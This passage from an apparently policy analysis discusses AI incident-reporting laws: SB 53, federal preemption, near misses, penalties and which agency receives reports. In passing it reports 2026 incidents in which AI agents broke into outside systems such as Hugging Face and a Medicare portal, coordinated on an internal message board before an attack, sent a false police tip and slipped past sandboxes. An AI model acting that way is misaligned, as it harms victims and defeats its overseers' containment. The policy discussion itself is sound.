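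The history of SB 53 supports sceptics who doubt that this rule meets less resistance than others. Anthropic endorsed the bill only days before the legislature passed it, after legislators had narrowed its triggers and reduced its fines over the summer. The Frontier Model Forum still wants precise thresholds and voluntary reporting of near misses. New York and Illinois don't provide separate evidence, because their definitions are nearly the same as California's. Silence about Moran's much broader bill would also be weak evidence, since companies have little reason to fight a bill that isn't advancing.

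Two facts count against the sceptics. Several of the largest developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, which includes a duty to report cybersecurity breaches. That duty will probably apply far more often than California's law. OpenAI also asked for a wider duty after an incident that the existing law did not cover, though it could have stayed quiet if it had valued SB 53 only for being harmless.

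OpenAI asked for a fairly narrow rule, however. Lehane's September proposal would require prompt written notice to affected parties when a model gets around another organisation's security controls without permission and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. It would probably cover four of the seven main incidents of 2026: the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and those by Gemini and Claude. It would not cover the visa applications, the false police tip or the failed attempts on Epoch AI's website. It also would not cover agents that gather on a message board inside OpenAI's own network, which was the most important warning before the July attack.

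Lehane also supports federal reports of "other serious AI incidents" but says OpenAI is still working out which ones, so the hardest question remains open. OpenAI's request shows that it will accept a duty to report in some circumstances, but not whether it would accept one that applied before anyone outside the company was affected.

### Is reporting a poor substitute for limits?

In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, even though it included incident reporting and audits. Officials can learn from a report that containment failed, but the report does not fix the failure. Legislators can also pass a reporting law, say they have dealt with AI safety and move on.

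Several senators have considered going further than incident reporting. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company could breach that duty even if no incident occurred.

Supporters of reporting can answer that officials need to know how containment fails before they can write sensible limits. The worry that one weak law will reduce support for stronger ones has not come true in California, where legislators were preparing a much stronger bill a little over a year after Newsom signed SB 53. The evidence that persuaded them came from companies' voluntary disclosures, victims and outside researchers, not from the reports SB 53 requires.

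### What would happen if the duty grew?

The explanations lead to different predictions about which changes companies would fight.

| If companies accept reporting because... | They should tolerate | They should resist |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks no release | Near misses and shorter deadlines | Reports that let a regulator suspend a model |
| Few companies have to file | More triggers for the same companies | Lower thresholds, or duties on every business that runs an agent |
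| They already keep the records | Longer forms | New duties to monitor agents and store logs |
| Both sides of the safety debate can use it | Any trigger that produces useful evidence | Triggers that bury officials in trivial reports |
| It protects candid companies | Broad triggers with outside checks, if they already disclose a lot | The same changes, if they disclose little |
| Incidents hurt outsiders | Reports of break-ins at other organisations | Reports of deception or harmless escapes inside the laboratory |
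| The triggers almost never apply | Changes that produce very few extra reports | Anything that makes filing routine |

OpenAI's request fits the explanation about outsiders especially well. OpenAI also wanted a requirement to monitor models in training. That seems to contradict the explanation about existing records, but OpenAI had already begun paying for such monitoring, while its competitors might have had to start.

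California's AB 1 will be a poor test of these predictions because it would change the triggers, deadlines, thresholds and oversight all at once. If a company opposes the bill, its comments on the reporting clause will show its view of mandatory reporting better than its overall position does.

### Should a federal law replace the state ones?

Supporters of reporting have disagreed more sharply over preemption than over any detail of the reports. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would still have displaced the main parts of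 the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The best argument for a single federal rule is that an escaped agent can cross state borders. A company trying to contain one should not have to work out whether New York's 72-hour deadline or California's 15-day deadline applies, and which of several forms to fill in. In a 2025 letter, Lehane added that a federal agency can run safety tests that a state cannot, including those that require sensitive information and national security expertise. Anthropic supported SB 53 but also said it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones.

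Opponents of preemption can point out that California had a reporting law in force throughout 2026, while there was no federal one. States can also correct a weak law faster, as AB 1 is meant to do. The July text did not tie preemption to the federal duties, so if a court had struck down those duties, the ban on state rules might have survived with nothing to replace them.

OpenAI prefers "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress later adopts nationwide. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, joked that this "seems kinda like normal federalism". Lehane says that harmonising the rules need not mean freezing them. This is a real change from OpenAI's earlier request that California accept compliance with other governments' schemes.

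Hashim and colleagues call it a "remarkable shift" that none of the three main federal bills in December would override stronger state laws. Congress could solve the problem of duplicate reports without overriding those laws by creating one federal form and sending completed copies to the states, which would be free to ask for more. Companies would still face different definitions of an incident, but a broad definition in the federal form would cover most of them.

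### Near misses and public access

The Forum fears that mandatory reports of near misses would hide serious incidents among trivial ones, while GovAI fears that without them regulators will learn only from disasters. A compromise would require reports of near misses in which an agent got past the last safeguard, and leave the rest to voluntary sharing. Companies would then have to report an escape that caused no harm only by luck, but not an attempt that the sandbox stopped.

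Some people who want broad reporting to the government do not want the public to read the reports. The California Chamber's coalition compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. SB 53 reflects some of that concern and exempts incident reports from public records requests.

Newsom's experts argued that outsiders need access to companies' own findings about risk, citing the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. Even members of Congress have struggled to get basic facts about the 2026 incidents, and Casar's questions have gone unanswered. Publishing a count of incidents by company and severity would answer some of those questions without helping an attacker, but companies may dislike it because the public would compare the totals.

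### Liability and penalties

Companies want a safe harbour, or at least limits on who can use a report, because of the legal risk that Hoefer describes. Victims can reply that reporting an incident should not make a company harder to sue if its agent broke into their servers. The California Chamber's coalition also worried that the original developer might be held responsible for a model that somebody else had modified.

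Penalties have changed a lot. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed fines for SB 53 ranging from $10,000 for an unknowing and harmless violation to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that put lives at risk. New York's legislature had just passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million. Higher fines discourage companies from hiding incidents, but they can also make lawyers so cautious that engineers stop writing things down.

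The coalition also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. That is reasonable for a clerical error, but it would make a reporting deadline almost unenforceable. A company could miss the 15-day limit, wait for the attorney general to notice, and file within 60 days of the warning without penalty.

### Smaller developers and open models

Lehane wants federal safety requirements to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and Anthropic agrees that start-ups should not carry unnecessary burdens. Their best argument is that small companies have fewer people to handle paperwork and are less likely to train a dangerous model.

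The California Chamber's coalition argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that smaller firms can build powerful models. Newsom had made a similar criticism of SB 1047. This approach would extend the reporting duty to more companies, which is a surprising position for a business group. It would also exempt large models that pose little danger, which may have appealed more to the coalition's members.

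The coalition called it "infeasible" for developers of open models to report incidents involving systems they do not control. That objection is sound only when the developer knows nothing about the incident. The law could require these developers to report incidents in their own testing and any others they learn about, without expecting them to monitor every copy.

A small developer could probably accept a rule that only requires it to report incidents, since this costs little until something goes wrong. Audits and continuous monitoring cost money every year, and a legislature could require them only of larger companies while still requiring every company to report a serious escape.

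### Which agency should receive the reports?

The July draft of California's SB 53 sent incident reports to the attorney general, but the final law sends them to the state's emergency office. The Assembly committee had asked whether a prosecutor was the right person to respond quickly to an emergency. Companies may also speak more freely to an agency that cannot sue them. But the office has little power to demand answers when a report is vague, and the attorney general can still receive a copy.

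OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, the main federal institution for frontier safety. CAISI already tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement, so its staff would understand a technical report better than most officials. But it could also be slow to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. The White House has instead asked a Pentagon official to design its reporting process. The Pentagon is better placed to handle secrets and hostile attackers, but it may share less with the public. It would also be an odd first contact for a foreign health agency asking whether an American company's AI agent had been on its servers.
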